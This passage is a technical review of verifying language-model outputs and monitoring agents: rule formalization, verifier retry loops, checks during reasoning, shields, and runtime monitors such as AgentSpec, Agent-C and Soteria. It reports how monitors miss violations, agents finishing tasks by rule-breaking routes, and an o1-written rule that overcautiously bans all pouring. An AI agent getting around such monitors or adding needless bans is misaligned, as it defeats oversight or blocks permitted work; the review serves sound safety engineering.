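Companies often keep their rules in long documents, with exceptions scattered across sections. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes an Amazon Web Services service that translates such documents into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against them. A language model reads the document in pieces and produces a list of variables, each with an English description, and a list of rules. The system merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A separate program then looks for unused variables and rules that contradict one another.

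An airline's refund rules show why this is useful. One passage denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later passage grants one to passengers who were denied boarding. The language model translated them as two separate rules:

operated ∧ ¬travelled → ¬refund
deniedBoarding → refund

When an airline turns a passenger away from a flight that then leaves, one rule requires a refund and another forbids it. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a verifier that only checked whether the rules imply the chatbot's answer would accept any answer about this passenger. The system therefore checks for contradictions first, and it returned both rules so that a person could add the missing exception.

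The chatbot's answer needs translating as well. To reduce errors here, the system makes three translations with language models, and a solver tests whether they agree in meaning. An and colleagues compared this with a single translation on 1,689 judgments about answers to questions on written rules:

| Translations | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
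|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27 of 558 | 317 of 1,131 | 7.8% |
| Three, all in agreement | 10 of 558 | 169 of 1,131 | 5.6% |

They report these results as soundness of 98.4 and 99.4 per cent. Soundness here is the share of all decisions that are not wrong acceptances, so a system that rejected everything would score 100. The cross-check cut the false acceptance rate from 4.8 to 1.8 per cent, but the system then rejected 85 per cent of correct answers, and about one in 18 accepted answers was still wrong. That may suit a chatbot that can revise its answer or hand the customer to a person, but it would be frustrating in an agent that has to finish tasks alone.

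This test used the language model's rules without correction. An and colleagues also measured the effect of human correction on the airline's rules. On 62 test cases, the uncorrected version accepted 2 of 18 wrong answers and 11 of 44 correct ones. After people spent several hours correcting it, it accepted none of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones. The people who made the corrections had already seen about two thirds of the cases, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

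Some of that work was interpretation. The document allows a refund if departure is at least five hours late, but doesn't say whether passengers who flew anyway qualify. Checking can't settle such a question, so someone with authority over the rules has to decide, and the decision should go into both the document and the formula.

### Reading the clauses and keeping versions

Most people who know the rules can't read logic, so they need an English version of each formula. If a language model writes that version, it may describe the rule the formula was meant to express instead of the one it does express. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that language models explain cloud access rules fluently but can't reliably reason about their exact meaning. Amazon's service avoids this risk by filling in fixed templates such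 as "if … then …". A template must also match its formula, and the one for VeriPlan's meatball rule didn't.

Someone who reads every clause can still miss what the clauses do together. Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that computes which requests a set of rules allows and summarises them readably. It uses a language model only to simplify the result. When people reviewed rule changes with this tool, their accuracy on the hardest part of the task rose from 39 to 93 per cent.

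The same approach works for new versions of any specification. Suppose the depot buys a truck that holds two packages, and an engineer edits the preconditions of "load". A solver can list short plans that one version accepts and the other rejects. The faulty plan from the introduction, which loads p2 while p1 is still on board, should now pass. If a plan that loads three packages also passes, the engineer has removed the limit instead of raising it. Test cases need versions as well. Vaccarino and colleagues have released a corrected set of floor-tile problems, and scores on it won't be comparable with scores on the old set.

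### When one model writes both the plan and the specification

A verifier catches a mistake in a plan only if the specification doesn't contain the same mistake. Suppose a language model overlooks the dispatcher's rule about p2 when writing both the nine-step plan and the specification. The specification then omits the rule, so the verifier accepts the plan.

Suppose a rule has a 10 per cent chance of being misread in the plan and a 10 per cent chance of being misread in the specification. If the errors are independent, both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. But if a misreading in the plan makes the same misreading in the specification 80 per cent likely, both are wrong 8 per cent of the time, and eight times as many bad plans can get past the verifier.

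Language models repeat their mistakes. Vaccarino and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 translate 500 logic problems three times each. About 23 per cent of its first translations gave the wrong answer, but the three attempts disagreed on only seven problems, so a majority vote could correct almost none of these errors. *Grading the Graders* points out that a second language model, though external to the first, isn't independent of it if the same causes lead both to err.

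Models from different developers should share fewer misreadings, but the improvement may be small, since the nine frontier judges were worth only two independent votes. Amazon's results are consistent with shared errors. If three translations had each let through 4.8 per cent of wrong answers independently, requiring all three to agree would have reduced the rate to about 0.01 per cent, but the actual rate was 1.8 per cent. Correlated translations may not be the only reason, because all three relied on the same unreviewed rules.

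The most reliable way to get independence is to have language models translate less. In the game-testing work of Balyo and colleagues, an expert writes the actions once for hundreds of tests, the starting state comes directly from the game, and a language model translates only the goal. A delivery company could likewise take the positions of its trucks and packages from its own database.

A model or person who hasn't seen the plan should translate whatever remains, working from the original request. People should write the test cases, since a model that has misread a rule will write tests that confirm its misreading. A solver can help by generating situations and computing whether the finished specification allows each one. A dispatcher who sees "the truck collects p1 first: allowed" can tell that something is wrong without reading any logic.

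## Connecting the verifier to generation

Once the specification is ready, a program has to pass candidate outputs from the language model to the verifier and decide what to do when the verifier rejects one. The simplest design waits for a complete answer, checks it, and asks for another if it fails. Newer designs check the model's reasoning before the model has finished.

### The basic loop

```
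function solve(task, budget):
    prompt = write_prompt(task)
    repeat budget times:
        text = language_model(prompt)
        candidate, problems = parse(text)
        if there are no problems:
            for each verifier:
                add verifier(candidate) to problems
        if there are no problems:
            return candidate
        prompt = write_prompt(task, text, merge(problems))
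    return "no solution found"
```

The format check comes first because a plan validator can't execute a plan it can't parse. The loop returns the parsed candidate instead of the model's text, since the text might describe a different plan from the one the verifiers checked. A verifier that crashes or times out has to report a problem, because the loop accepts a candidate when no problems are reported.

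The last line lets the system abstain. *SokoBench* (2026), which combines language models with planners on box-pushing puzzles, stops after three failed attempts and tells the user that it couldn't find a satisfactory solution.

Kambhampati and colleagues call this kind of system LLM-Modulo. They distinguish "hard" critics, which check correctness, from "soft" critics, which assess qualities such as style and may themselves be language models. The loop can return a plan once all the hard critics accept it. A "metacontroller" merges the feedback, and can pass on each critic's comments in turn, summarise them, or direct the model towards a different kind of plan. People help to write the specification but take no part in the loop, partly because someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be steering the model to the answer.

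If the hard critics are sound and together cover the whole specification, any plan the loop returns meets the specification, but the model may never propose such a plan. With VAL as the critic, language models solved 82 per cent of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70 per cent of Logistics problems. They solved only about 10 per cent in a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, where they rarely produced plausible plans.

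### Why repeated attempts help less than expected

If each attempt is correct with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1, ten attempts find a correct candidate 65 per cent of the time.

Real attempts aren't independent, because the same model is working on the same task. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, perhaps because it misreads a rule. Its average success rate is still 10 per cent, but ten attempts now solve only about 45 per cent of the tasks, and no number of attempts can solve more than half.

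In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), seven language models wrote short Python programs and had up to four chances to repair each one after seeing the error message from a failed test. Gemini 2.5 Flash initially failed 93 of 257 problems in one benchmark. Its first round of repairs fixed 59, and the later rounds fixed 13 of the remaining 34, then 4 of 21, then 1 of 17. The share fixed in each round fell from 63 to 6 per cent, whereas it would have stayed roughly constant if every repair had had the same chance of success. It fell because the remaining problems were increasingly the ones the model couldn't solve.

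### The LLM-Modulo tests of 2024

Gundawar and colleagues tested the loop on four scheduling tasks, with up to ten rounds per problem. In travel planning, the model must choose flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions within a budget. In trip planning, it must order visits to three to ten cities using only direct flights. The other two tasks are arranging to meet friends around a city and finding a time when everyone is free. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

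| Task | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, ten rounds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Trip planning | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting planning | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o's large improvement in trip planning also calls for caution because its first attempts did worse than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which solved 6.2 per cent. Something other than planning ability, such as the required format, may have lowered its initial score. GPT-4o still solved only six of the 200 ten-city trips after ten rounds.

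The critics came from the benchmarks' code. For trip planning, they checked the length of each stay, the flights, and whether the traveller was in the right city for each event. The task in meeting planning was to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic checked only that each meeting was feasible, so a plan that missed some friends unnecessarily could pass.

Gundawar and colleagues then varied the loop, mostly using GPT-4o-mini on calendar scheduling:

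- Asking for several schedules in each prompt had the largest effect. It raised success after ten rounds from 61.6 to 87.4 per cent, though it also produced many more candidates, so the comparison isn't at equal cost.
- Deleting options that the critics had ruled out raised GPT-4o's success in travel planning from 21.1 to 36.1 per cent. For example, the system removed a flat with a minimum stay of seven nights from the prompt for a five-day visit. GPT-4o-mini hardly benefited.
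- Telling the model only that its schedule didn't work was consistently worse than listing the faults. Giving just the first fault worked about as well as giving all of them.
- Including earlier failed schedules in the prompt helped, with little further benefit beyond ten. Adding the criticism of those schedules made no significant difference.
- Adding "Think step-by-step" to the prompt raised success to 68.5 per cent. Current reasoning models already do this without the instruction.

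### What to include in the feedback

For the faulty truck plan, the next prompt could contain any of these messages:

- The plan fails.
- Step 4, "load p2 at B", fails because the truck isn't empty.
- Step 4 fails, and the actions possible at that point are "drive to A" and "unload p1 at B".

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared error messages with different amounts of detail in 50 simple text games. The model had up to four attempts to write a plan of at most four commands. With only the raw error message, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 28 per cent of the games. Adding the position of the error and the rejected command raised this to 36 per cent, and adding a list of allowed commands raised it to about 70 per cent. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Feedback in ordinary prose worked about as well as feedback in JSON.

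Such lists work well in these games because two correct steps are enough to win. In one game, the model tried to open a chest that was already open. The list included taking a spork out of the chest, which was the goal.

In longer plans, the actions allowed at the point of failure may not include a good repair. The faulty truck plan fails at step 4, but the real mistake was loading p1 at step 2, and neither of the two actions possible at step 4 undoes it. A planner can sometimes find the earlier mistake, and feedback that identifies it would probably be more useful.

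*Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in railway puzzles. The model has to lay all the missing track before a simulator sets several cars moving at once. In three runs on 180 puzzles, GPT-6.1 Terra's first layout failed 417 times. After each failure, the model received images of what went wrong and submitted a new layout. The reported fault was gone in 175 cases, compared with 70 when the model started again without feedback. But only 43 of those 175 layouts solved the puzzle. The cars share track, so a change that helps one car can block or delay another.

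Even very detailed feedback may not be enough. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that language models struggle to make full use of external feedback. The most detailed feedback in the study came from a stronger model that could see the correct answer.

### Repairing a candidate or starting again

Feedback uses tokens because the model has to read its earlier answer and the criticism, so it should be compared with fresh attempts that use the same number of tokens. Li and colleagues made this comparison with a budget of 40,000 tokens per puzzle. Fresh attempts solved 40.6 per cent of the puzzles and attempts with visual feedback solved 39.1 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The graph colouring experiment with GPT-4 had a similar result in 2023.

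Feedback did help in tests by Arya and colleagues, in which a language model wrote rule lists for a robot and PRISM checked them. On randomly generated grids, feedback raised the share of verified cases by about 14 percentage points over independent restarts with the same limit on rounds. On other kinds of problem, restarts without feedback achieved most of the full method's improvement over a single attempt.

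*Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) suggests that feedback can be useful without being used to repair a particular candidate. In the study, a language model wrote programs that construct numerical versions of operations such as the gradient. With the verifier's full measurements in the prompt, 55.0 per cent of the programs passed an external check, compared with 16.7 per cent without a record of earlier attempts. The number of accepted programs per million tokens was also higher, at 85 instead of 38. After a failure, however, revised programs passed at almost the same rate (20 of 42) as new ones (25 of 55). The model may have learned from the measurements what good programs look like in general.

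The type of fault may determine whether a repair is worth trying. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), feedback from a proof verifier and a solver raised the share of correct proofs from 56.4 to 79.7 per cent, and from 54.5 to 97.5 per cent for a Claude Opus model. These figures compare the first attempt with the last of several, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Models recovered most often when the proof had valid syntax and reached the right conclusion but contained a faulty step, repairing 125 of 159 such proofs. Similarly, Arimbur found that models fixed about 77 per cent of undefined-name errors, but only about 45 per cent of programs that ran and gave the wrong output.

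A reasonable default is to try one or two repairs, then start again without the failed candidate in the prompt. Before relying on this, a developer should compare it with using only fresh attempts, on a sample of tasks and with the same number of tokens for each method.

### Choosing a retry budget

In Arimbur's tests, the first two of four repair rounds produced 76 to 95 per cent of the total improvement. Ray and Goyal found that a model that saw only raw error messages solved no more games with eight attempts than with four. When the model had the list of allowed commands, the extra attempts let it solve one or two more of the 15 games. More attempts therefore seem most useful when each prompt contains new information.

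Harder tasks can justify more attempts if the model is strong enough. On 200 difficult railway puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5 per cent at the first attempt and 59.5 per cent within five. GPT-6 Astra went from 19.5 to 39.5 per cent. The other seven models solved at most 10 per cent even with five attempts.

If the verifier isn't fully sound, each retry is also another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Suppose one candidate in ten is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate and 5 per cent of wrong ones. The process ends with an accepted wrong answer 4.5 per cent of the time with a single attempt, and about 25 per cent of the time with up to ten independent attempts. A retry limit that is safe with VAL may therefore be unsafe with a language model as the verifier.

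### Checking the reasoning while it continues

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens after an early mistake. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, describe a system that looks for such mistakes while the model is still working:

1. At regular intervals, the system creates a *fork*, a second run of the model that starts from the reasoning so far. It asks the fork for the values the verifiers need, such as the current position in a maze and the number of turns taken.
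2. The verifiers check these values while the original run continues. Each verifier returns "satisfied", "violated" or, if a value is missing, "unknown".
3. If a verifier finds a violation, the system discards everything the original run has written since the fork, adds the feedback, and lets the model continue from there.
4. If the model exceeds the limit of five corrections, the system returns "No solution".

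Reasoning without violations takes no longer than usual, although the forks use extra tokens. For agents, the system reads tool calls directly and delays any call that would change data until the verifiers finish.

Bhat and colleagues compared this method with applying the same verifiers only to finished answers. Both methods allowed up to four runs per problem with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Token counts are percentages of the number used by a single run without verification.

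| Task | Accuracy without verification | Accuracy, finished answers checked | Tokens | Accuracy, reasoning checked | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0% | 99.5% | 106 | 99.5% | 69 |
| Large logic puzzles | 79.2% | 97.4% | 145 | 99.5% | 117 |
| Mazes | 88.5% | 88.8% | 100 | 97.9% | 133 |
| Spatial relations | 74.7% | 74.8% | 100 | 85.3% | 154 |
| Lean programs | 56.1% | 64.0% | 216 | 76.5% | 226 |
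| Lean specifications | 25.4% | 33.3% | 270 | 42.3% | 279 |

The benefit of checking the reasoning depends on how much a verifier can check from the finished answer alone. In the Game of 24, a program can check the whole solution, so checking the reasoning and checking the finished answer were equally accurate, but checking the reasoning used about a third fewer tokens. A maze question may ask only for the number of right turns. A verifier can't tell from that number whether the path went through a wall, and the token count suggests that checks on finished answers almost never triggered another run.

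The first correction usually matters most. In the mazes, it raised the average probability the model assigned to the right answer from 40 to 88 per cent. Later corrections had less effect, because the model had often already recovered.

The system can still return incorrect answers. For the Lean tasks, the verifier was Lean's compiler, which checks whether a program compiles but not whether it does what the user asked. For spatial relations, the verifier rejected only claims that contradicted the given facts, so a claim that the facts neither proved nor ruled out would pass.

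The same issue affected a test with telecommunications customer service agents, where most of the improvement came from a better specification. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote verifiers from the company's written rules, and these raised the Qwen model's success rate from 32.2 to 42.1 per cent. Bhat and colleagues then studied runs on ten training tasks and found requirements that the written rules had omitted or misstated. For instance, the benchmark required a data top-up of exactly 2 GB, while the rules allowed up to 2 GB. Adding these requirements raised the success rate to 71.1 per cent. Also checking that the agent had completed every requested action raised it to 87.7 per cent, with slightly fewer tokens than the unaided agent used.

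### Stopping at the first valid plan

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, apply a similar idea to robot plans written in PDDL. Their system watches for words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", which often signal a change of direction. It then pauses the model, saves its state, and has a separate branch write out the plan implied by the reasoning so far. VAL checks this plan, and the system responds in one of four ways:

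- If the plan is valid, it stops the model and returns the plan.
- If every step is possible but the plan doesn't reach the goal, it lets the model continue.
- If a step is impossible, it adds VAL's diagnosis to the reasoning.
- If the same kind of fault appears at three checkpoints in a row, it tells the model to reconsider its whole strategy.

Stopping early can prevent a model from abandoning a good plan. In a domain about moving passengers by lift, the largest model tested failed 32 of 100 tasks with one unaided attempt at each. In 27 of those failures, the monitor had found a valid plan earlier in the model's reasoning.

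Xu and colleagues used 500 tasks from five planning domains and three DeepSeek models. The table gives the results for the two larger models, with the average number of output tokens per task.

| Method | Solved, 14B model | Tokens | Solved, 32B model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 54.8% | 2,808 | 82.8% | 1,955 |
| Stopping at a valid plan, no corrections | 60.0% | 2,943 | 88.6% | 1,920 |
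| SafeInferCom | 78.2% | 3,220 | 93.2% | 2,337 |
| Up to three full attempts with feedback | 83.2% | 4,014 | 92.6% | 2,290 |
| SafeInferCom in up to three attempts | 90.8% | 3,952 | 98.4% | 2,119 |

Corrections during the reasoning accounted for most of the 14B model's gain. That model did even better with the ordinary loop of complete attempts, but used more tokens. Combining the two methods gave the best results and used fewer tokens than the ordinary loop. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, even the combination raised success only from 10.4 to 19.6 per cent.

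SafeInferCom took about as long on average as a single attempt with the 32B model (130 seconds versus 132). But repeated interruptions made the slowest cases slower, raising the time within which 95 per cent of tasks finished from 276 to 357 seconds.

The planner Fast Downward solved all 500 tasks, so it would have been the better choice here. Xu and colleagues intend SafeInferCom for settings that have a validator but no suitable planner. In one such setting, a simulated household, it raised the 14B model's success rate from 20 to 59 per cent but used 3.6 times as many tokens.

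Both systems need access to the model's reasoning, and SafeInferCom also has to save and restore the model's internal state. Companies that offer closed models usually don't allow this, so developers who use those models can usually check only tool calls and finished answers.

### Errors in the extraction step

VAL can check a plan exactly, but neither system's verifiers can read the model's reasoning directly. A language model first has to extract a plan or a set of values from that reasoning, and it can extract them incorrectly.

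How often this happens depends on what the system extracts. Bhat and colleagues found five wrong values and 15 missing ones among about 12,000 maze states. They found no errors in 14,587 tool calls, which have a fixed format that an ordinary program can read. Extracting a whole plan is harder. Xu and colleagues compared 128 extracted plans with their own reading of the reasoning and found that 87.5 per cent matched. When GPT-4o extracted the plans, only 62.5 per cent matched, because GPT-4o often added actions that the reasoning didn't contain.

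SafeInferCom returns the same extracted plan that VAL accepted, so an extraction error can't make it return an invalid plan. The error can still make the system interrupt good reasoning to report a mistake that isn't there. In interwhen, the extracted values are separate from the final answer, so an extraction error can also make the system miss a real mistake and accept a wrong answer.

Bhat and colleagues analysed the effect of such errors with a simple model in which the reasoning is either on track or off track after each step. Let δ be the chance that unaided reasoning goes off track in one step, and γ the chance that it recovers. In the long run, it is on track for a share of steps equal to

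γ / (γ + δ).

Suppose that, at each step, a model with a verifier stays on track with probability a if it is already on track, and recovers with probability b if it is not. The long-run share of steps on track is then b / (1 − a + b). False alarms reduce a if they disrupt good reasoning, while correct alarms increase b if the feedback works better than the model's own attempts to recover.

Suppose a weak model has δ = γ = 0.1, so without a verifier it is on track half the time. A verifier detects 90 per cent of its mistakes, and the feedback fixes 80 per cent of those. The verifier also raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of correct steps, and the model stays on track after 70 per cent of these false alarms. The share of time on track then rises from 50 to about 87 per cent. But the same verifier can make a stronger model slightly worse. If δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the share falls from 98.0 to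 96.9 per cent. Bhat and colleagues suggest giving milder feedback if false alarms are likely, for example by asking the model to consider a suggestion "if appropriate".

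## Blocking actions while an agent is running

An agent can discard a bad line of reasoning, but it often can't undo a payment or a delivery. A runtime monitor therefore checks each action just before the agent carries it out and blocks any that would break a rule. Many monitors don't help a blocked agent find a permitted way to continue or finish its task.

### Shields

Unlike simpler runtime monitors, a shield accounts for what could happen later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to compute one for a reinforcement learning agent from a temporal logic rule and a rough model of the environment. The rule must forbid something from ever happening, so that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

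One example is a controller that opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litres flow out whether it is open or closed. The controller must never let the tank overflow or run dry. To limit wear on the valve, it must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the controller wants to open the valve. A monitor that looks one second ahead would give these verdicts:

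| Second | Action | Highest possible level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the valve | 97 | allowed |
| 2 | Keep it open | 99 | allowed |
| 3 | Keep it open | 101 | blocked, because the tank could overflow |
| 3 | Close it | 99 | blocked, because the valve has been open for only two seconds |

Both of the first two steps were allowed, but they can leave the controller with no allowed action at all.

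A shield avoids this by working backwards from such dead ends. Let Post(s, a) be the set of states that could follow if the agent takes action a in state s. In the tank example, a state consists of the water level, the valve's setting and how long it has had that setting. The calculation starts with W₀, the set of all states that break no rule, and repeatedly removes states from which the agent might be unable to stay in the set:

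Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : Post(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ for some action a}.

With finitely many states, this process eventually stops changing and leaves a set W. The shield permits action a in state s only if Post(s, a) ⊆ W. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines safe states in the same way, as states from which the agent has a strategy for staying in safe states whatever the environment does.

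For the tank, the first round removes the state "99 litres, open for two seconds". The second removes "97 litres, open for one second", because the valve has to stay open and the level could reach 99. Opening the valve at 95 litres could lead to the state removed in the second round, so the shield forbids it. By the same reasoning, it forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres. The combined model of the tank and its rules has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

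A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can replace a forbidden action with a permitted one after the agent chooses. Replacement also works for an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. In a driving simulation, an agent that learned without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed. Shielded agents also learned faster in most of the tests, but in the video game Seaquest the shield made no difference to performance.

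Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields block an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. This result and the safety guarantee both depend on the model. If 3 litres could enter each second, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, and the level could reach 102.

A shield also does not ensure that the agent finishes its task, because a truck can obey every rule about what it must never do by staying in the depot. Developers can partly address this by adding a rule that the agent must never enter a state from which a planner can prove the goal is unreachable.

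Some rules can't be guaranteed to hold because outcomes are partly random. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs shields for rules that must hold with at least a given probability, using models whose probabilities are uncertain.

### Rules triggered by actions

A shield is hard to build for an agent that changes bookings or writes emails, because the agent's actions contain free text, its environment includes people, and nobody has a finite model of either. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defences for such agents check rules on individual tool calls.

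Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for rules of this kind. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. The dispatcher's rule about p2 could look like this:

```
rule @p1_waits_for_p2
trigger load
check
    package_is_p1
    !p2_has_arrived
enforce
    stop
end
```

The conditions are short Python functions that can read the agent's earlier steps. A rule can stop the agent, require the user's permission, make the language model reconsider, or carry out a fixed action such as slowing a car down.

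In a test with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, a coding agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. They flagged nothing in two categories where the agent hadn't produced the requested fault. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent of attempts. Reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.

A simulated household robot carried out up to 79 per cent of hazardous instructions without AgentSpec, depending on the type of hazard, and none with it. AgentSpec also reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Checking the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a run. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the rules might catch fewer unforeseen risks.

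OpenAI's o1 also wrote rules. Its rules for the household robot had a precision of 95.6 per cent and a recall of 71.0 per cent, so they missed about three hazards in ten. Some were also too strict. For example, o1 banned pouring altogether when given the vague requirement to avoid pouring liquids with unsafe results, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

### Checking that a permitted continuation exists

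AgentSpec checks the next action against what has happened so far, so it can allow a step that makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a customer service agent must send the customer a confirmation after changing a booking, and must send a customer nothing more after deleting their contact details. The agent changes a booking, but before it sends the confirmation, the customer asks it to delete their details. The deletion breaks neither rule at that moment, but afterwards the agent can't follow both.

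Agent-C, a system by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, can detect this. It adds the proposed call to the record of the run so far, τ, and has an SMT solver test whether

τ ∧ Ψ

is satisfiable, where Ψ stands for all the rules. A solution is a way of continuing the run that satisfies every rule. If none exists, Agent-C rejects the call. Here it would reject the deletion until the agent had sent the confirmation.

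The solver can choose both the later calls and their results, so this check is based on the environment's best-case behaviour, while a shield's calculation is based on the worst case. For the water tank, this check would permit opening the valve at 95 litres, because the water might drain as fast as it flows in.

Agent-C enforces the rules while the language model is writing a tool call. With an open-weight model, it checks the type of each argument as the model produces it, then checks the complete call against the rules. If the call fails, Agent-C discards the tokens back to the tool's name and generates an alternative from there. Companies that host closed models don't provide the token probabilities this requires, so when a closed model's call fails, Agent-C has the model generate a whole new one. If Agent-C runs out of attempts, it records an error and executes nothing.

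Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests for an airline and an online shop under written rules. With Agent-C, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent. GPT-5's rule-following rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent and its task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. The smaller Qwen3-32B completed 25.5 per cent of the shop tasks without a monitor, 37.4 per cent with AgentSpec and 53.3 per cent with Agent-C.

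Agent-C's guarantee covers only runs that end normally. If the agent stops before sending a required confirmation, Agent-C can mark the run as an error but can't make the agent send it. Agent-C also assumes that no other program changes the tools' data during a check.

### Predicting violations

ProbGuard, a 2026 system from the AgentSpec group, tries to warn of violations early. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining AgentSpec-style rules with predictions from a learned Markov chain. The chain's probabilities come from recorded runs, and a probabilistic model checker can use them to compute the chance of a later violation.

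Suppose that in 50 recorded runs the truck reached A with p1 waiting there and p2 still at B, and that the agent loaded p1 too early in 30 of them. The estimated risk is 60 per cent, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The truck has to pass through A, so the risk is already 60 per cent at the depot. A monitor with a 50 per cent threshold would intervene before the truck leaves, whereas a shield would let it leave, because at A it can still drive on to B and obey the rule.

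An early warning is useful if a person needs time to step in. But in this example, 40 per cent of the interventions would interrupt runs that would have followed the rule anyway. The estimates also apply to only one agent, so a new language model would need new recordings.

| Monitor | When it permits an action | What it needs besides the rules |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | No rule's conditions hold at this point | Code that tests the conditions |
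| Agent-C | Some continuation satisfies every rule | Functions that read the tools' data |
| Learned Markov chain | The predicted risk is below a threshold | Recorded runs of the same agent |
| Shield | The agent can keep the rules whatever the environment does | A finite model of the environment |

### The verifier tax

Blocking most of an agent's bad actions doesn't necessarily mean it will complete tasks safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 2,970 runs on τ-bench with two small open models. In the basic design, the model called tools directly. In the guarded design, the same model made a plan, proposed an action and checked that action against the rules. After a rejection, it could revise the action, with up to three attempts per turn.

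The table gives percentages of runs. Safe success means that the agent completed the task without breaking any rule.

| Model and tasks | Success, basic | Safe success, basic | Success, guarded | Safe success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

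GPT-OSS-20B's verifier blocked 94.1 per cent of rule-breaking proposals on the shop tasks, but agents completed less than 1 per cent of those tasks without breaking the rules. Agents that completed tasks mostly did so by other routes that also broke the rules. The two designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the basic one, although part of the increase went to a separate planning step.

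One reason that 94 per cent isn't enough is that a single missed violation makes a run unsafe. If an agent makes ten rule-breaking proposals in a run and the verifier blocks each with a probability of 94 per cent, it blocks all ten only 54 per cent of the time. That alone wouldn't push safe success below 5 per cent, but these models also failed most tasks outright. The verifier was a prompted language model, not a sound program, and it had approved nearly all the actions that the agents carried out. (The design let an action through after three rejections in one turn, but this happened in only 28 runs.)

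The study doesn't show that blocking reduced safe success, which was already between 0 and 2.6 per cent without a verifier. Rejections also made little difference to overall success. Agents succeeded in 18.7 per cent of runs with a verifier rejection but no tool errors, compared with 21.3 per cent of runs with neither. The low success rate after a block therefore seems to be mainly because the models were weak at these tasks.

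Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover better and recommend replacing some of the language model's judgments with checks in ordinary code. Agent-C's results support both points. Agent-C checked the rules with a solver, and stronger models completed more τ-bench tasks with it than without it. Dantas and colleagues gave the verifier-tax finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study that nobody had independently replicated by August 2026.

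### Proving a plan before the agent acts

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, gives the agent something to follow after a block. It works in three stages:

1. Before acting, a language model writes a plan with branches for different situations. The program verifier Dafny checks that every tool call meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules.
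2. While the agent acts, a monitor checks each call against the rules and blocks any that would break one.
3. After a block, the agent consults the remaining steps of the plan to find another way forward.

Suppose an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only if the customer hasn't taken any of the flights in it. A language model writes a plan that looks up the reservation, checks that the booking is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. Dafny rejects this plan because it can reach the cancellation without checking for flights already taken. The language model gets the failed rule as feedback and can retry up to eight times. If no plan passes every check, the agent uses the best partly verified one, and the monitor still enforces all the rules.

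Checking a plan can also cover actions the agent must take later. One rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can't enforce this by blocking the write, but Dafny can check that every path through the plan includes the later read.

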